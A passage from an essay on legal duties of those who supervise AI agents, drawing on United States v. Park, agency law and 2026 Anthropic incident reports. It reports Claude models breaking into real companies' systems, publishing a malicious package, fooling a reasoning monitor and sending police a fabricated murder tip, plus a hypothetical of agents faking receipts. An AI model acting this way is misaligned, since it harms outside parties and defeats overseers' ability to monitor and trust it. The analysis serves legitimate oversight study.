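The developer may know that its model tends to impersonate officials but not know about these tenants. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can block the behaviour for every customer overnight. But it cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download, so in that case it has to meet most of its duty before release.

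### The president of Acme Markets

American law already has a stricter rule for some executives. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told him about unsanitary conditions at the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse in late 1971, and the agency wrote to him about them in January 1972. Park consulted the company's legal vice president, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. When the inspectors returned in March, conditions had improved, but they still found signs of rodents.

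In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold an executive's conviction over contaminated food. A jury had convicted Park on five counts, and the trial court had fined him $250. The government had to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. It did not have to show that he knew about the contamination or took part in the violation. The majority said executives have a duty to seek out violations and, above all, to put measures in place to prevent them. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence.

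Park argued that he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. The majority thought the earlier trouble in Philadelphia had put him on notice that he could not rely on this arrangement. That reasoning would apply well to a manager who gives a task to an AI agent, learns that the agent has gone wrong in one office, and leaves it running in another.

Justice Potter Stewart dissented, although he accepted that an executive could be guilty for failing to take proper care. He objected that the trial judge had let jurors convict Park for having a "responsible relation" to the situation, without telling them to look for any wrongdoing. Justice Rutledge had made a similar complaint about the word "permitting" in Yamashita's case.

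A superior must do more under the Park rule than under Article 28(b), but the penalty is usually much lighter. A first offence is normally a misdemeanour, with a maximum of one year in prison. Two egg company executives each received three months in prison after a 2010 salmonella outbreak. The rule applies only where a statute makes the harmful result an offence. Food and drug law does this for contaminated food, but no general American statute does so for harm caused by AI agents.

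### The standard of care in agency law

Lawyers can also start from the civil law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses it to analyse a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves unclear which methods the user has authorised, when the agent should check with her, and whether it may delegate work to other agents. Kolt groups such problems under information asymmetry (the agent has information its user lacks), discretionary authority and loyalty.

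The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the main American summary of this law, requires an agent to be as careful as agents normally are in similar circumstances. It also makes a principal, the person the agent acts for, liable to outsiders for carelessly choosing, training or supervising the agent. The second duty is more useful for AI, since a program cannot pay damages. It resembles the "should have known" test, but leads to compensation rather than a conviction. Applying it to software is still an analogy, because the *Restatement* defines an agent as someone who has agreed to act for the principal.

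Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as monitoring and enforcement, will be enough when agents make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and to support liability for the harm they cause.

### Claude on the open internet

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published several reports on its Claude models acting on real systems during tests. The reports are Anthropic's accounts of its own mistakes, so they warrant some caution, but they include enough dates to examine who knew what and when. Examining this does not imply that anyone broke the law.

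Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

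In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional company, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. A third model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the company as real.

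By Anthropic's account, neither firm knew before 21 July that the machines were online. But Anthropic already knew that its models could be reckless. It acknowledges in its September report that it had previously published milder examples, including one in which a model used low-level access to search for users' credentials. It had also switched off its usual safeguards against hacking so that it could measure what the models could do.

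The obvious thing to check was whether the test machines were isolated. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated a break-in, so a test like Article 28(b) would not cover this period. Under a "should have known" test, the missed checks would matter a great deal.

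On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It identified the three incidents the next day. On 27 July it tried to contact the affected organisations but could reach only two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

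This was a quick response to a warning about somebody else's models. The Rwanda tribunal's judges required information about a superior's own subordinates, so they might not have counted OpenAI's disclosure as notice. Companies that train similar systems in similar ways have good reason to treat each other's accidents as warnings.

In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found runs that the first review had missed and discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved internet access. On 9 September, it reported that it had found nothing else as serious.

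Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude believed the real systems were part of the exercise. After more analysis, the company concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

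The inquiry also found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated version of one exercise. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though Anthropic was unsure how far this predicts their behaviour on the real internet. One kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. An officer who supervises a platoon only by reading its own reports risks being misled in the same way.

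These facts partly support Kolt's doubts about monitoring. Volume was a bigger obstacle than speed, because no human staff could read 481 million transcripts. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough for somebody watching to intervene.

In a separate case, the superior was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which reported on 4 August on its own tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access here, so a faulty setup was not to blame. The institute controlled the runs and Anthropic had trained the model, and each could correct only its own part. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests.

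### A false tip to the police

The least destructive incident is probably the most informative about reporting. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It had seen nobody, and according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of the killer.

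Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. So somebody had thought about the danger of letting a model act on real websites, and they should also have asked who would receive what it submitted.

Anthropic had more reason to ask by the end of July, when it had just found that models in one kind of test were reaching real organisations. It could then have checked which of its other automated tests used live websites. In August it searched far beyond cybersecurity, but its September report does not make clear whether that search included this test. A search for break-ins might have passed over the tip anyway.

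Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company shut down the testing process responsible and added a new check for future tests. It told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. (A note in the company's own report gives 8 October as the date it shared the finding, after finishing a technical review.)

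The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that they learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them, and then found it marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators.

Most of the delay was in detection, but the nine days between finding the tip and telling the police are harder to explain. In July Anthropic had contacted the hacked organisations three days after identifying the incidents. The tip was less serious, but until Anthropic asked, it could hardly have known that the tip was in a spam folder. For all the company knew, a detective was looking for a man who didn't exist. It could have sent the police a short warning on the first day and finished its technical review afterwards.

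On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with cases in which Claude had exploited a software flaw or got around a fee or access restriction. Some involved government websites. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Like grounding a whole fleet, this step does not depend on knowing why the model sent the tip.

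### Correcting one agent among many

Each of the four cybersecurity incidents Anthropic examined in September involved Claude instances working alone. Companies increasingly run agents in teams, where stopping only the agent that misbehaved may not be enough.

Suppose the property company has ten agents that share a record of their work, and one of them gets credit for delivering letters by faking the receipts. A manager notices, rejects the fake receipts and lets the team carry on. The other agents may have seen the trick in the shared record and could still copy it.

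They might also fake receipts without having seen anyone do it. If all ten run on the same model, whatever led the first agent to cheat could lead the others to cheat too.

Punishing one soldier may deter the rest of his unit, but nobody should assume that correcting one agent will deter the others. If the manager has reason to think the problem could spread, rejecting the fake receipts is probably not an adequate measure. She should also check the other agents' work, and perhaps restart them without any record of the trick.

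The company could find out whether a restart is necessary by putting a rejected fake into a test team's record and counting how many agents copy it.

### Duties without a war crime

Notice, inquiry, correction and reporting are useful duties for anyone who runs an AI agent, and a company could adopt them without a new law. The Claude incidents suggest reporting needs its own deadline, because a company that is still investigating will usually find a reason to wait. They also suggest inquiry should begin before anyone complains, since neither the police nor the two hacked organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

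The criminal stigma of command responsibility should not extend to people who run AI agents. A conviction under Article 28 connects a superior with genocide or war crimes, which is out of proportion to forgetting to forbid an agent from submitting forms. For most failures of supervision, fines, compensation or dismissal would be enough. Criminal charges could still make sense for an executive who knew that an agent was harming people and left it running.

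Civilian managers can't use military discipline either. They cannot court-martial an engineer, and a model has no career that they could threaten. They have to rely on the powers Musema had over jobs and equipment, and on the technical ability to stop the agent.

The requirement of an underlying crime is hard to meet even for the false tip. Pennsylvania law makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. A person who sent that tip might be guilty, but criminal law does not recognise a guilty mind in Claude, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic meant to deceive the police. A rule requiring a guilty subordinate would therefore fail here for the same reason as in the colonel's case.

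The Park rule avoids this difficulty because the food statute makes it an offence to hold food in conditions that contaminate it, regardless of whether whatever caused the contamination had any intent. Lawmakers could also define some harms by AI agents without reference to intent, such as sending false information to the police or entering a computer system without permission. They could then penalise a responsible manager who had the power to prevent or correct the harm and carelessly failed to do so. Stewart's dissent is a good reason for the statute to require carelessness explicitly.
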